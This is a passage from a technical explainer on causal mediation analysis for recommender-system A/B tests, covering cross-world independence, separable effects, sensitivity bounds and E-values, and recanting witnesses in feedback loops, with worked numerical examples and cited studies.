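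The mediation formula weights these averages by the shares of each taste under the old ranking, giving 0.8 × 41 + 0.2 × 49 = 42.6 minutes. The estimated natural indirect effect is therefore 45 − 42.6 = 2.4 minutes, and the estimated natural direct effect is 42.6 − 40 = 2.6 minutes. An auditor would report that 48% of the gain came from changing people's tastes, when the true figure is zero.

If the company had recorded spare time before the test, the formula would give the right answer. Within each column of the table, users of the new ranking watch for the same time whatever their taste, so the indirect effect is zero in both groups. Without that record, an analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the data, because a taste that really added 8 minutes of viewing under the new ranking could produce the same data. The analyst could at most calculate how strong a hidden trait would have to be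 to overturn the result.

In principle, an experiment could reveal the mistake. If the company could give the taste to randomly chosen users, it would see that their viewing did not change.

### The cross-world objection

Even this experiment would miss another kind of error. Suppose the company could assign both rankings and tastes at will. One experiment would show how long people watch under the new ranking with each taste, which gives the distribution of Y(1, m). Another would show which tastes develop under the old ranking, which gives the distribution of M(0). The company would still not know how Y(1, m) and M(0) are related in the same person. As *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains, researchers can combine the two sets of results if they assume *cross-world independence*, Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0), but they cannot test this assumption. Step 2 of the derivation relies on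 it.

Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, describe the trial needed to test this assumption. Researchers would observe someone under one treatment, return everything to its earlier state, and then observe the same person under the other treatment. This looks hopeless for tastes, because the first policy may already have changed them.

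In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, Robins and Richardson (2010) constructed a case in which the formula gives the wrong direct effect even though every prediction about experiments on the treatment, mediator and outcome is correct. Andrews and Didelez offer a medical version. Knee replacement may improve quality of life partly by helping people walk faster. Suppose a gene damages natural knee joints and makes surgical scars worse. Without surgery, the gene slows walking. With surgery, it no longer affects walking, because the joint is artificial, but it lowers quality of life through scarring. The gene never influences both walking speed and quality of life in the same situation, so it does not confound them in the ordinary sense, but it does connect walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery.

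The video app could have a similar problem. Suppose short clips are hard to find under the old ranking, so only the 20% of users who search a lot develop a strong taste for them. The new ranking shows clips to everyone, and half of users develop the taste whether or not they search. But it also uses search histories to choose clips, so heavy searchers with the taste get better clips and watch longer.

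| | Heavy searchers (20%) | Other users (80%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong taste under the old ranking | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Strong taste under the new ranking | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Minutes under the new ranking with the strong taste | 73 | 48 | 53 |
| Minutes under the new ranking without it | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Under the old ranking, everyone would watch 40 minutes with the taste and 30 without it. All the averages are therefore the same as in the original short-clips example, including those the company would get by assigning tastes at random. The formula again gives 37 minutes for the new ranking with the old tastes, which implies a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of 6. But the people who would have the taste under the old ranking are all heavy searchers, so the correct average is 0.2 × 73 + 0.8 × 33 = 41 minutes. The direct effect is therefore 9 and the indirect effect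 is 2.

Andrews and Didelez calculated how large such errors could be in the knee example under many combinations of plausible values. When quality of life was simply high or low, the error in the direct effect was at most 4 percentage points, but the relative error could reach almost 70%. On a continuous scale, the error reached about three standard deviations of the unexplained variation in quality of life. It was largest when the gene strongly altered how much walking speed mattered after surgery. Searching has the same role on the app as the gene does here, since it raises the value of the taste under the new ranking from 15 minutes to 40.

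Researchers can also do without cross-world independence and report a range for the direct effect. Suppose the outcome is whether a user returns the next day. Under the old ranking, 20% of users have the strong taste and 40% of all users return. Under the new one, half have the taste, and 80% of them return, compared with 50% of the rest, so 65% return overall. The total effect is 25 percentage points, and the mediation formula gives a direct effect of 16. Robins and Richardson's bounds allow any direct effect from −10 to 30 points. They describe such bounds as the narrowest possible under their assumptions, while *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) describes them as valid but perhaps wider than necessary. Either way, most of the precision of the 16-point estimate comes from cross-world independence, which the company can't check.

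### Pearl's defence and its critics

Pearl defends cross-world independence by deriving it from a model of how the data arise. In a *structural equation model*, each variable is a function of its direct causes and an error term that stands for everything else:

M = f(A, ε₁) and Y = g(A, M, ε₂).

A user has the same error terms under either policy, so their taste under the old ranking is f(0, ε₁), and their viewing under the new ranking with taste m is g(1, m, ε₂). If the two error terms are independent, so are these two quantities, and cross-world independence follows. The analyst only has to judge whether taste and viewing share causes that the model omits. Pearl accepts that nobody can test this, but he considers it much the same as the confounding assumptions researchers routinely make.

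On this view, the searching example shows only that the analyst left out a common cause. If the company had recorded search habits before the test and applied the formula separately to heavy searchers and everyone else, it would have got the correct 41 minutes.

No experiment on rankings and tastes would have shown the company that anything was missing. Robins and Richardson compare Pearl's model with weaker ones that make the same predictions about every experiment on the variables in the graph but do not identify the natural direct effect. Pearl's extra assumption therefore yields an estimate that no such experiment could refute, and some critics conclude that it is not scientific. Robins and Richardson are more cautious. They note that many experiments that would test an ordinary causal claim are infeasible or unethical, and that even a feasible one relies on the untestable assumption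 that the intervention changes only what it is meant to change.

Their caution seems right for a platform. Nobody has a clean way to assign a taste, so ordinary confounding is also hard to test. In practice, spare time and mood are probably bigger threats than a trait like searching, which has to influence taste only under one ranking and viewing only under the other. But a company that claims to have avoided ordinary confounding by experimenting on tastes would still have to argue for cross-world independence.

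Lai, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Reframing cross-world independence for identifying path-specific effects*, trace violations of cross-world independence to omitted mediators, such as scarring in the knee example, and recommend measuring more of them. This makes the problem more concrete, but the analyst then has several paths to separate instead of two, and separating all of them requires stronger assumptions.

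Another option is to assume that, for each person, the new ranking adds the same number of minutes whatever their taste. Identifying the direct effect then doesn't require knowing which taste the person would have had under the old ranking. Imai and colleagues note that others have called this assumption very restrictive and unrealistic. It fails in the short-clips example, where the new ranking adds 3 minutes without the taste and 13 with it, and it would probably fail for any ranking that serves a new taste better than the old ranking did.

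### Splitting the policy into two parts

The main reply to the cross-world objection starts from a scenario in which, as Pearl pointed out, the natural direct effect equals the result of an ordinary randomised trial. Robins and Richardson explain that the two are equal because the scenario implicitly adds new variables to the causal graph. Their running example is a trial of giving up smoking, with high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. If nicotine caused heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the rest of the smoke caused them only in other ways, a trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would measure the direct effect of smoking. Researchers call effects defined by splitting a treatment into parts like this *separable effects*.

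A ranking might also have two parts, one that shapes tastes (T) and one that serves today's content (C). In an ordinary A/B test, both parts always come from the same ranking, but the company could in principle assign them separately by changing the ranking partway through. Users' tastes at the start of the ninth week depend on what they saw in the first eight, while the content they get that week depends on the ranking then in use. The company could give some users the old ranking for eight weeks and the new one in the ninth, so that they see the new ranking's content with the tastes that the old one produced. Their average viewing that week, Y(C = 1, T = 0), takes the place of Y(1, M(0)) and describes conditions that a real person could experience.

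Comparing this group with users who had the old ranking throughout would give the direct effect, and comparing it with users who had the new ranking throughout would give the indirect effect. In the searching example, the group would average 41 minutes, so the company would see that the formula's 37 was wrong. In the spare-time example, it would average 45 minutes, the same as users who had the new ranking throughout, so the indirect effect would correctly be zero. The company would not need to measure anyone's tastes in either case.

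Separating the two effects requires that the taste-shaping part affect later viewing only through disposition. This is doubtful, because eight weeks of the new ranking also change what the system knows about a user, which accounts the user follows and which of the best videos they have already seen. Unless the company made these the same for all groups, their effects would count as preference change. The content-serving part must also not alter disposition before the company measures viewing. A week of the new ranking may start to change tastes, but a single session may be too short to measure engagement well. Finally, users must not react to the switch itself, for example by watching less because their feed is suddenly unfamiliar.

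A company that has only ordinary A/B data can still estimate separable effects, and *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) notes that this does not require cross-world independence. If T affects viewing only through disposition and C does not affect disposition, then

E[Y(C = 1, T = 0)] = Σₘ E[Y | C = 1, M = m] P(M = m | T = 0).

Since both parts match the policy in an ordinary test, the right-hand side is again the mediation formula. The equation also assumes that disposition and viewing have no hidden common causes, including among users for whom the two parts differ. Spare time would therefore bias the estimate by 2.4 minutes and searching by 4 minutes, as before. The advantage is that the company could find these errors by running the experiment with the two parts separated.

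*On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect* (2025) argues that the separable effects may no longer measure mediation if the policy also changes something else that affects both disposition and viewing, such as sleep. It may also be hard to imagine how the policy could be divided into separate parts. Robins and Richardson think it is useful to try to describe such an intervention, because researchers sometimes discover that it is far-fetched. With a chatbot, the same warm sentence may please a user today and deepen their attachment for tomorrow, so its designers could not put the two effects into different sentences. They could only make the chatbot warm in one period and cold in the next.

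## Estimating the split and testing its sensitivity to hidden confounding

The short-clips example needed only four averages and two percentages, because each user either had a strong taste for short clips or did not, and no other difference between users mattered. In a real test, users also differ in many other ways, such as age and past viewing, and a taste usually has more than two levels, so many groups of similar users contain nobody with a given level of taste. Analysts use statistical models to estimate the missing averages. They can then use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how much the result would change if a hidden trait, such as spare time, affected both taste and viewing.

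### Fitting two models and simulating the missing viewing time

Imai and colleagues describe an approach that works with many kinds of model. For the video app it has six steps:

1. Fit a *mediator model*, which predicts each user's disposition from their ranking and from characteristics the company recorded before the test.
2. Fit an *outcome model*, which predicts minutes from the ranking, the disposition and the same characteristics. It should include an interaction between ranking and disposition, so that a taste can be worth more minutes under one ranking than under the other.
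3. For each user, use the mediator model to draw one disposition at random from those they might have under the old ranking, and another from those they might have under the new one.
4. Use the outcome model to predict the user's minutes under the new ranking with each of these dispositions, and under the old ranking with the old-ranking disposition.
5. Repeat the draws many times and average the predictions over draws and users. This gives the three averages that define the two effects, including E[Y(1, M(0))].
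6. Draw a new sample of users from the original one, with replacement, and repeat steps 1 to 5. Doing this about 1,000 times shows how much the estimates vary from sample to sample, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. This is a *bootstrap*.

Suppose a light viewer would have a 10% chance of acquiring the strong taste under the old ranking. The outcome model predicts that under the new ranking she would watch 50 minutes with the taste and 30 without it, so her simulated viewing averages 32 minutes. The 37 minutes in the short-clips example is the average of this figure over all users.

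The simulation matters most when viewing does not rise in a straight line with taste. Suppose each extra point on a taste score doubled viewing, and a user was equally likely to score 0 or 2. The user might watch 20 minutes at a score of 0 and 80 at a score of 2, an average of 50. An analyst who put the average score of 1 into the outcome model would get 40.

With linear models, the analyst can skip the simulation. Let the two models be

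M = α + bA + e₂ and Y = β + dA + gM + hAM + e₃,

where e₂ and e₃ are errors that stand for everything the models leave out. The natural direct effect is then d + hα and the natural indirect effect is b(g + h). In the short-clips example, α = 0.2, b = 0.3, d = 3, g = 10 and h = 10, which gives 5 minutes and 6 minutes as before.

Models make better use of small samples than simple group averages do. In simulated data with 50 people, Imai and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals for the pure indirect effect contained the true value 82% of the time with group averages and 92% of the time with models. With 500 people, the figures were 92% and 95%. But the models they fitted had the same form as the ones that generated the data, and a platform's analysts can't count on their models matching the real process.

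In a randomised test, a *multiply robust* estimator approaches the right average as the sample grows if either the mediator model or the outcome model is correct. It compares the outcome model's predictions with actual viewing under the new ranking, giving more weight to users whose taste is more common under the old ranking.

Suppose a bad outcome model for the short-clips example predicts that everyone watches 43 minutes with the new ranking. The prediction is 10 minutes too high for the half without the taste, who watch 33 minutes, and 10 minutes too low for the half with it, who watch 53. Users without the taste get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and users with it get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average weighted correction is 0.5 × 1.6 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = −6 minutes, which lowers the estimate from 43 to the correct 37.

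Under further conditions, analysts can also use flexible machine-learning models with these estimators and still obtain valid confidence intervals. The estimators do not remove bias from hidden traits. In the spare-time example, a multiply robust estimator would still give an indirect effect of 2.4 minutes when the true effect is zero.

### Platform experiments that have estimated a split

*How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?* (Li, Grahl and Hinz, 2022) reports a randomised field experiment on an online bookshop's website. Personalised recommendations raised customers' propensity to buy by 12.4% and the value of their baskets by 1.7%. Recommendations also enlarged the *consideration set*, the products a shopper weighs up before choosing, and led people to look at each book in it more intensively. These two changes accounted for much of the gain, and the number of books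 considered accounted for considerably more of it than the intensity did.

The experiment randomised the recommendations but not the consideration sets, so the split depends on the disposition condition. That condition is hard to accept without good data on what people came for, because someone looking for a birthday present probably browses more and buys more than someone passing time. Dividing the gain between number and intensity also requires assumptions about how the two affect each other.

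At the bookshop, the recommendations raised purchases both directly and by changing how customers browsed. In the Etsy test described earlier, the loss from reduced searching cancelled more than half of the direct gain in buyers, leaving a total effect too small to distinguish from zero. Yin and Hong estimated both effects from two linear regressions with an interaction. The interaction mattered little, since starting from the other ranking's search clicks changed each effect by less than 0.01 percentage points. For the value of goods sold, the estimated loss through search (−0.42%) exceeded the direct gain (+0.17%), which was indistinguishable from zero.

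The standard error of the indirect effect on the proportion of buyers was less than a fifth of that of the total effect. A mediation analysis can therefore produce a clear result from an inconclusive A/B test, which makes it attractive to companies. But the standard error measures only random error, and buyers' intentions could bias the estimate by far more than the standard error.

The direct and indirect effects can have the same sign. In a second Etsy test, a change to adverts raised advert clicks by 9% and reduced search clicks by 0.8%. Yin and Hong estimated that the change lowered the proportion of buyers by 0.14% directly and by 0.23% through reduced searching, but only the second effect was statistically significant.

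A more recent example comes from Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2022 experiment in which the researchers gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions. Among the 22,856 users in the sample, 28.8% of those who got an upvote asked another question within four weeks, compared with 27.1% of the rest, and 18.4% answered someone else's, compared with 16.3%. An upvote may encourage a user directly. It also moves the question up the rankings, which makes an answer more likely, and getting an answer may bring the user back.

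Wachs and colleagues estimated that, among users whose questions had no answer when the experiment began, receiving an answer accounted for 20% of the effect on asking and 60% of the effect on answering. They call these figures a benchmark rather than causal estimates because they think the disposition condition is "almost certainly violated".

Their argument about asking is better supported. If upvotes encouraged further questions only by attracting answers, getting an answer would have to raise the chance of asking again by 34 percentage points. Among users without an experimental upvote, those who got an answer were only 7 points more likely to ask again, and part of that gap probably reflects enthusiasm they already had. Most of the effect on asking must therefore have come from something other than attracting answers.

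The estimate for answering is less reliable. The researchers measured answers received and answers given over the same four weeks, so some users may have helped others before anyone helped them. When they counted only answers given in weeks four to eight, the upvote had no detectable effect. About a third of the sampled questions also dropped out, mostly because users deleted them, and more often in the control group. Depending on whose questions dropped out, the total effect on answering could be between −1.2 and 2.9 points, although it stays positive for users with a single upvote.

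Engagement can also be the mediator instead of the outcome. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a tutoring system raised exam scores by about 0.15 standard deviations, and attributes almost all of the gain to students' greater engagement. Software is making such analyses routine. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a tool for business experiments in which an analyst assumes a causal graph, names a mediator and obtains the mediated effect with a single function call that does not test the graph.

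The mediator in each of these studies is a behaviour or event that a company can log, such as a search click, a book page viewed or an answer received, rather than a preference. Someone who searches Etsy less because she has already found a lamp through the new module has the same taste in lamps as before. If the question is how much engagement came from changing users' preferences, most of Etsy's "indirect" effect probably belongs to the direct path, and so does any bookshop purchase made because a recommendation showed the customer an extra title. These experiments show that companies can do the calculation on real data, but they do not estimate the preference path.

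### How much a hidden trait would change the estimate

Imai and colleagues summarise hidden confounding by ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors e₂ and e₃ in the two linear models. The error e₂ is the part of a user's taste that the ranking does not explain, and e₃ is the part of their viewing that neither the ranking nor their taste explains. Spare time would make ρ positive, and use of other apps could make it negative. The disposition condition implies that ρ is zero.

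An analyst can't estimate ρ from the data. A regression always chooses the coefficient for taste so that the leftover variation in viewing has no correlation with taste, whatever the truth is. But if the company randomised the ranking, and a taste is worth the same number of minutes under both rankings (h = 0), the analyst can calculate the indirect effect for any assumed ρ:

Indirect effect = (b s₁/s₂) [r − ρ √((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

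- b is the change in average disposition that the new ranking causes.
- s₁ is the standard deviation of minutes among users with the same ranking.
- s₂ is the standard deviation of disposition among users with the same ranking.
- r is the correlation between disposition and minutes among users with the same ranking.
- ρ is the assumed correlation between e₂ and e₃.

The data supply everything except ρ. s₁ and r describe the variation that remains after accounting for the ranking alone, before taste is added to the outcome model. If the models include characteristics such as age, all of these quantities describe what remains after accounting for those characteristics too.

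The formula follows from two equations. Among users with the same ranking, minutes vary by ge₂ + e₃, where g is the true value of the taste in minutes. The covariance between taste and minutes is therefore r s₁s₂ = g s₂² + ρ s₂s₃, where s₃ is the standard deviation of e₃. The variation in minutes that has no linear relationship with e₂ comes entirely from e₃, so s₁²(1 − r²) = s₃²(1 − ρ²). Solving these equations for g and multiplying by b gives the formula.

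Suppose the new ranking moves a taste score by b = 0.3, minutes have a standard deviation of s₁ = 20, the taste score has a standard deviation of s₂ = 1, and r = 0.2. The term outside the brackets is then 6 minutes. If the A/B test found a total effect of 5 minutes, the split depends on ρ as follows:

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect (minutes) | Direct effect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
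| 0 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | −1.4 | 6.4 |

All five rows fit the data equally well. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, the indirect effect grows without limit, so under this model the data alone do not restrict it.

The indirect effect is zero when ρ equals r, the correlation between taste and viewing among users with the same ranking. A bigger experiment does not raise this break-even value. With ten million users, a company might estimate an indirect effect with a tiny standard error, yet a ρ of 0.02 could reduce it to zero. In the Stack Overflow experiment, the estimated effect through receiving an answer would fall to zero at a ρ of about 0.08 for asking questions and 0.24 for answering them.

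The likely sign of ρ matters as much as its size. In the experiment on news reports about the Ku Klux Klan, Imai and colleagues estimated that greater concern for public order lowered students' tolerance of the Klan by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. The estimated effect would be zero only if ρ were −0.68. Allowing for sampling error, they could not rule out a zero effect for any ρ between −0.79 and −0.49. They worried about conservatism as a hidden trait, but it probably makes ρ positive, so correcting for it would make the estimated drop in tolerance larger. On a video app, spare time also makes ρ positive, but the indirect effect there is an increase in engagement, so correcting for spare time makes the estimate smaller.

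Etsy's study shows how the errors can be correlated in practice. Yin and Hong argue that their two regressions give the right answer even if other behaviour on the site is unmeasured, provided that all relationships are linear, but this argument seems wrong. Their proof requires the error in the purchase regression to average zero among people with the same module and the same number of search clicks. Suppose some people browse category pages more than others, and this browsing leads them both to search more and to buy more. Frequent searchers are then more likely to be category browsers, who would buy more anyway, so their average error is above zero. Yin and Hong note that such unmeasured behaviour makes the errors in the two regressions correlated. They leave a sensitivity analysis to future work, so it is unclear how much this correlation could change their estimate of the loss through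 search.

### Judging which values of ρ are plausible

A correlation between two error terms is hard to picture. Imai and colleagues therefore also express ρ in terms of how well a hidden trait would predict taste and viewing. If a single trait is responsible, then

ρ² = (share of the variation in e₂ that the trait explains) × (share of the variation in e₃ that it explains).

The trait could produce the example's break-even ρ of 0.2 by explaining 20% of each, or 10% of one and 40% of the other. A trait that explained less than 4% of one could not remove the indirect effect, even if it explained all of the other.

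The analyst can then compare these figures with the traits the company has measured. Suppose past viewing explains 10% of the remaining variation in taste and 15% of the remaining variation in minutes. A hidden trait of the same strength would give a ρ of √(0.10 × 0.15) ≈ 0.12, and the indirect effect would fall from 1.2 minutes to about 0.5. Two unrelated traits of that strength, working in the same direction, would give a ρ of about 0.24 and make the indirect effect slightly negative.

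A simpler method is to leave out each measured trait in turn and see how much the estimate changes. *Perceived emotional support mediates the association between childhood family adversity and adolescent mental health*, an analysis of British survey data, uses these changes as a plausible range for the bias from an unmeasured trait and subtracts them from the original estimate. If leaving out past viewing raised the app's indirect effect from 1.2 minutes to 1.6, a similar unmeasured trait might be inflating the 1.2-minute estimate by about 0.4.

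Wachs and colleagues provide similar evidence for Stack Overflow. Among control users, adjusting for user history, question quality and other characteristics reduced the association between receiving an answer and asking again by 26%, but reduced the association between receiving an answer and answering others by only 10%. Hidden traits therefore seem more likely to distort the estimate for asking, which also has the lower break-even value.

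These comparisons assume that hidden traits are no stronger than measured ones. This is optimistic for a platform, because companies have detailed records of what people watched but often know nothing about their mood, spare time or use of other apps. Leaving out one characteristic at a time can also make confounding look weaker than it is, because past viewing and past searching may carry much of the same information, so each can substitute for the other. Leaving out related characteristics together avoids this. It would be sensible to report results for traits at least twice as strong as the strongest measured one, particularly if the company has little information about users' lives outside the app.

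### Bounds and E-values

The formula for ρ assumes linear models. Ding and VanderWeele (2016), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, instead derive limits that hold whatever form the relationships take. An analyst specifies two ratios, here for an outcome such as returning the next day:

- The *importance ratio* (R₁) compares users of the new ranking who have the same taste. It is the highest chance of returning at any level of the hidden trait, divided by the lowest.
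- The *imbalance ratio* (R₂) is the largest number of times more common any level of the trait can be under the new ranking than under the old one, among users with the same taste.

Random assignment does not prevent such an imbalance, as the quiz example showed. If short clips are hard to find under the old ranking, the people who nevertheless acquire a taste for them there may have more spare time than those who acquire it under the new one. The two ratios combine into a *bounding factor*:

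B = R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂ − 1).

On the ratio scale, the true direct effect is at least its estimate divided by B, and the true indirect effect is at most its estimate multiplied by B.

In the earlier example about returning the next day, 40% of users return under the old ranking and 65% under the new one. An estimated 56% would return under the new ranking if their tastes had not changed, so the direct effect as a ratio is 56/40 = 1.4. If both R₁ and R₂ are 1.5, then B = 2.25/2 = 1.125. Dividing 56% by B shows that it could be as low as 49.8%, so the direct effect is at least 9.8 percentage points and the indirect effect is at most 15.2.

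B cannot exceed the smaller of the two ratios. So if R₂ is at most 1.2, the direct effect is at least 6.7 points, no matter how strongly the trait affects returning.

An auditor who suspects that spare time has inflated the estimated indirect effect through preferences needs a lower limit on that effect instead. Swapping the labels of the two rankings gives a lower limit, but only for the pure indirect effect, which leaves out the interaction.

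Analysts who don't want to choose the ratios can report how large they would have to be to explain the estimate away. If the estimated ratio is R, both must exceed R, and the larger of them must exceed

R + √(R(R − 1)).

Ding and VanderWeele apply this to a study of a genetic variant that affects lung cancer partly through smoking. The estimated direct effect was a ratio of 1.72. For hidden confounding to explain away that estimate, both ratios would have to exceed 1.72, and the larger would have to exceed 2.83. For the lower end of the confidence interval, 1.34, the larger would have to exceed 2.02.

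Smith and VanderWeele developed this threshold into the *mediational E-value*. Researchers usually interpret it as how strongly, on the ratio scale, a hidden trait would have to be associated with both the mediator and the outcome to explain away an effect. This reading is approximate because R₂ measures the trait's imbalance between test groups, not its association with the mediator. The imbalance is usually smaller than the association, but not always. In the example about returning, the direct effect has an E-value of 2.15. The indirect effect, with a ratio of 65/56 = 1.16, has an E-value of 1.6.

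Published E-values vary widely. *The contribution of work and health-related lifestyle to educational inequalities in physical health*, a study of older German workers, reports indirect-effect E-values of 1.92 for women and 3.06 for men. In *Potential Mediators of a School-Based Digital Intervention Targeting Six Lifestyle Risk Behaviours*, an analysis of a randomised trial with Australian adolescents, the significant effects other than the direct effect on tobacco use had E-values between 1.29 and 1.57. According to the analysis, a fairly weak hidden trait could explain these effects. Product changes often have small effects too, so low E-values are likely to be common on platforms.

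An E-value is only the estimated effect on a different scale, and the break-even ρ is only the correlation between taste and viewing, so neither shows whether a strong enough hidden trait exists. An E-value of 1.6 may be reassuring if the company has already adjusted for every strong predictor of viewing, but not if people with free evenings are twice as likely to return and the company hasn't recorded who has them.

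### Errors that these calculations do not cover

The simple formula for ρ fails if a taste adds more engagement under one ranking than the other, as in the short-clips example. An analyst who suspects such an interaction should include it and fit the two models jointly at a chosen ρ, as Imai and colleagues explain.

An analysis based on ρ can also miss violations of cross-world independence. In the searching example, search habits affect taste under one ranking and viewing under the other, so ρ is zero under both, yet the mediation formula is wrong by 4 minutes. Ding and VanderWeele's bounds allow for a hidden trait like searching. They require cross-world independence only among people who share that trait as well as the measured characteristics. The analyst still has to choose ratios large enough to cover the trait's effects.

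Errors in measuring taste are a separate problem, and a low ρ gives no protection against them.

Both methods also assume that the policy did not affect the hidden trait. Spare time before the test meets this assumption, but much of what happens during the test does not. In the first week, the new ranking may lead someone to follow a dozen comedy accounts that she would not have followed under the old ranking. Those accounts then influence both her taste in the eighth week and how long she watches. Neither ρ nor the bounding factor represents this kind of confounding, and ordinary adjustment for the accounts she followed would not remove it.

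## Feedback over time between recommendations and preferences

A user who follows comedy accounts in the first week can start a loop in which the system recommends more comedy, she comes to like it more, and she follows more comedy accounts. Such loops are normal for recommenders and chatbots because these systems adapt to what their users do. Because of them, the company generally cannot determine from its data how much of the gain in engagement came from changed tastes, even if it randomises the ranking and records every relevant variable.

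### One click over three sessions

The simplest version of the loop takes three sessions:

1. The ranking (A) determines whether the app offers a short clip near the top of the screen. The user either clicks on it (L = 1) or doesn't (L = 0).
2. The system responds to a click by recommending more short clips. Watching the clip may also give the user a strong taste for them (M = 1).
3. The user's viewing time (Y) depends on both the recommendations and the taste.

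The click therefore affects later viewing through both the recommendations, which are part of the direct path, and the user's taste, which is the preference path.

Suppose 20% of users click under the old ranking and 80% under the new one. Under either ranking, 60% of those who click develop the strong taste, compared with 10% of those who don't. The new ranking therefore raises the share of users with the taste from 20% to 50%. Minutes in the third session are

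Y = 28 + 2A + 10L + 10M.

Average viewing rises from 32 minutes to 43. Of the 11 extra minutes, 2 come from the ranking itself, 6 from the click's effect on recommendations (10 × 0.6) and 3 from changed tastes (10 × 0.3). The natural indirect effect is therefore 3 minutes, and the natural direct effect is the other 8.

An analyst who ignores the click will overestimate the effect of taste. Among users of the new ranking, 96% of those with the taste clicked in the first session, compared with 64% of those without it. Users with the taste average 49.6 minutes and users without it average 36.4, so the taste appears to add 13.2 minutes when it actually adds 10. The mediation formula then gives an indirect effect of about 4 minutes.

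Adjusting for the click gives a worse answer. Under either ranking, 60% of users who clicked have the taste, as do 10% of those who didn't, so the ranking seems to have no effect on taste and the estimated indirect effect is zero. The estimated direct effect is only 2 minutes. The other 9 minutes are missing from both estimates because the ranking produced them by changing who clicked, and the analyst has held clicking fixed.

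*Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) describes this as a deadlock. The analyst must adjust for the click because it influences both taste and viewing, but adjusting blocks the part of the preference path that runs through the click. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) notes that the problem is common when the mediator occurs long after treatment begins, as with taste measured after eight weeks.

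In this example, the analyst can still get the right answer. A regression on ranking, click and taste together would show that the taste adds 10 minutes, and multiplying that by the whole 30-percentage-point rise in the taste gives 3 minutes. This works because the taste adds the same amount of time for people who clicked and people who didn't. On a real platform, the amount probably differs between the two groups, because a recommender is designed to learn what people like and serve it.

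### The recanting witness

Suppose instead that the taste adds 20 minutes for users who clicked, because the system now recommends what they like, and nothing for users who didn't. The percentages who click and develop the taste are the same as before, but minutes are now

Y = 29 + 2A + 3L + 20LM.

Average viewing is again 32 minutes under the old ranking and 43 under the new one. To divide the 11-minute gain into a direct part and a part due to changed tastes, the analyst needs the average under the new ranking with the tastes that the old one would have produced. This average depends on both the click each person would make under the new ranking, which determines her recommendations, and the click she would make under the old ranking, which determines her taste. The test shows that 20% click under the old ranking and 80% under the new one, but not how many people would click under both.

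| | Everyone who clicks under the old ranking also clicks under the new one | Nobody clicks under both |
|---|---|---|
| Click under both rankings | 20% | 0% |
| Click only under the new ranking | 60% | 80% |
| Click only under the old ranking | 0% | 20% |
| Click under the new ranking and have the taste under the old one | 18% | 8% |
| Average viewing with the new ranking and old tastes | 37 | 35 |
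| Natural direct effect | 5 | 3 |
| Natural indirect effect | 6 | 8 |

Both columns fit the company's data perfectly. The left-hand column may look more plausible, but someone who clicks on the football clips shown under the old ranking might ignore the pranks shown under the new one.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, give a general rule for when this happens. Let g be the set of arrows along which the analyst wants to trace the effect. A variable R, other than the policy, is a *recanting witness* if the graph contains all three of these:

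- a path from the policy to R that lies in g;
- a path from R to the outcome that lies in g;
- a path from R to the outcome that does not lie wholly in g.

For the indirect effect, g contains the arrows A → L, A → M, L → M and M → Y, and leaves out A → Y and L → Y. The click meets all three conditions, through A → L, L → M → Y and L → Y. It is also a recanting witness for the direct effect, where the last two paths swap roles. The name refers to a witness who changes their story, because the calculation treats the click as a response to the new ranking on one path and to the old ranking on the other.

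Avin and colleagues illustrate the rule with the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. In the graph, pneumonia affects survival both directly and by leading doctors to prescribe antibiotics, so the part of AZT's effect that involves antibiotics cannot be separated out. Headaches affect survival only by leading patients to take painkillers, so the part that involves painkillers can be separated out.

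When there is a recanting witness, Avin and colleagues prove that even the results of every possible experiment on the variables in the graph would not determine the effect. When there is none, and no hidden common causes, the results do determine it. Their proof compares two imaginary populations, each with three equally common types of people. Retold with clicks:

- In one population, one type clicks only under the new ranking and the other two click only under the old.
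- In the other population, one type clicks under both rankings, one clicks only under the old and one never clicks.

In both populations, two-thirds of people click under the old ranking and one-third under the new one. No experiment can distinguish the populations, even one that forces people to click. But Avin and colleagues construct an outcome whose average differs between them when the two clicks are taken from different rankings. It is 1 in the first population and 5/6 in the second.

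This is why perfect randomisation of the ranking doesn't help. It shows how many people click in each group, but not what the same person would do under each ranking. Randomising clicks as well would show the effect of clicking, but still not who would click under which ranking. Pearl's assumption of independent error terms doesn't help either, because the figures in the table already rely on it. Detailed records from before the test narrow the range only if they predict who would click under each ranking.

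In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) apply the result to systems that make a series of decisions, including recommenders that can influence their users' preferences. They conclude that experiments cannot identify these effects beyond a single time step. The designer of a simulation can add the missing assumptions, but a company studying real users cannot.

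The problem arises only if the ranking affects early clicks, early clicks affect tastes, and early clicks also affect later viewing in some way other than through tastes. A company could remove the last effect by fixing what users see for a while.

Otherwise, the analyst can still make part of the split. In the example, 2 of the 11 minutes come from the ranking without involving clicks or tastes, and the other 9 involve the click. The analyst can report that taste accounts for 6 to 8 minutes. This range is narrow because the example has only one click. In an eight-week test, each session can produce clicks that affect both later tastes and later recommendations.

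### Drawing tastes at random

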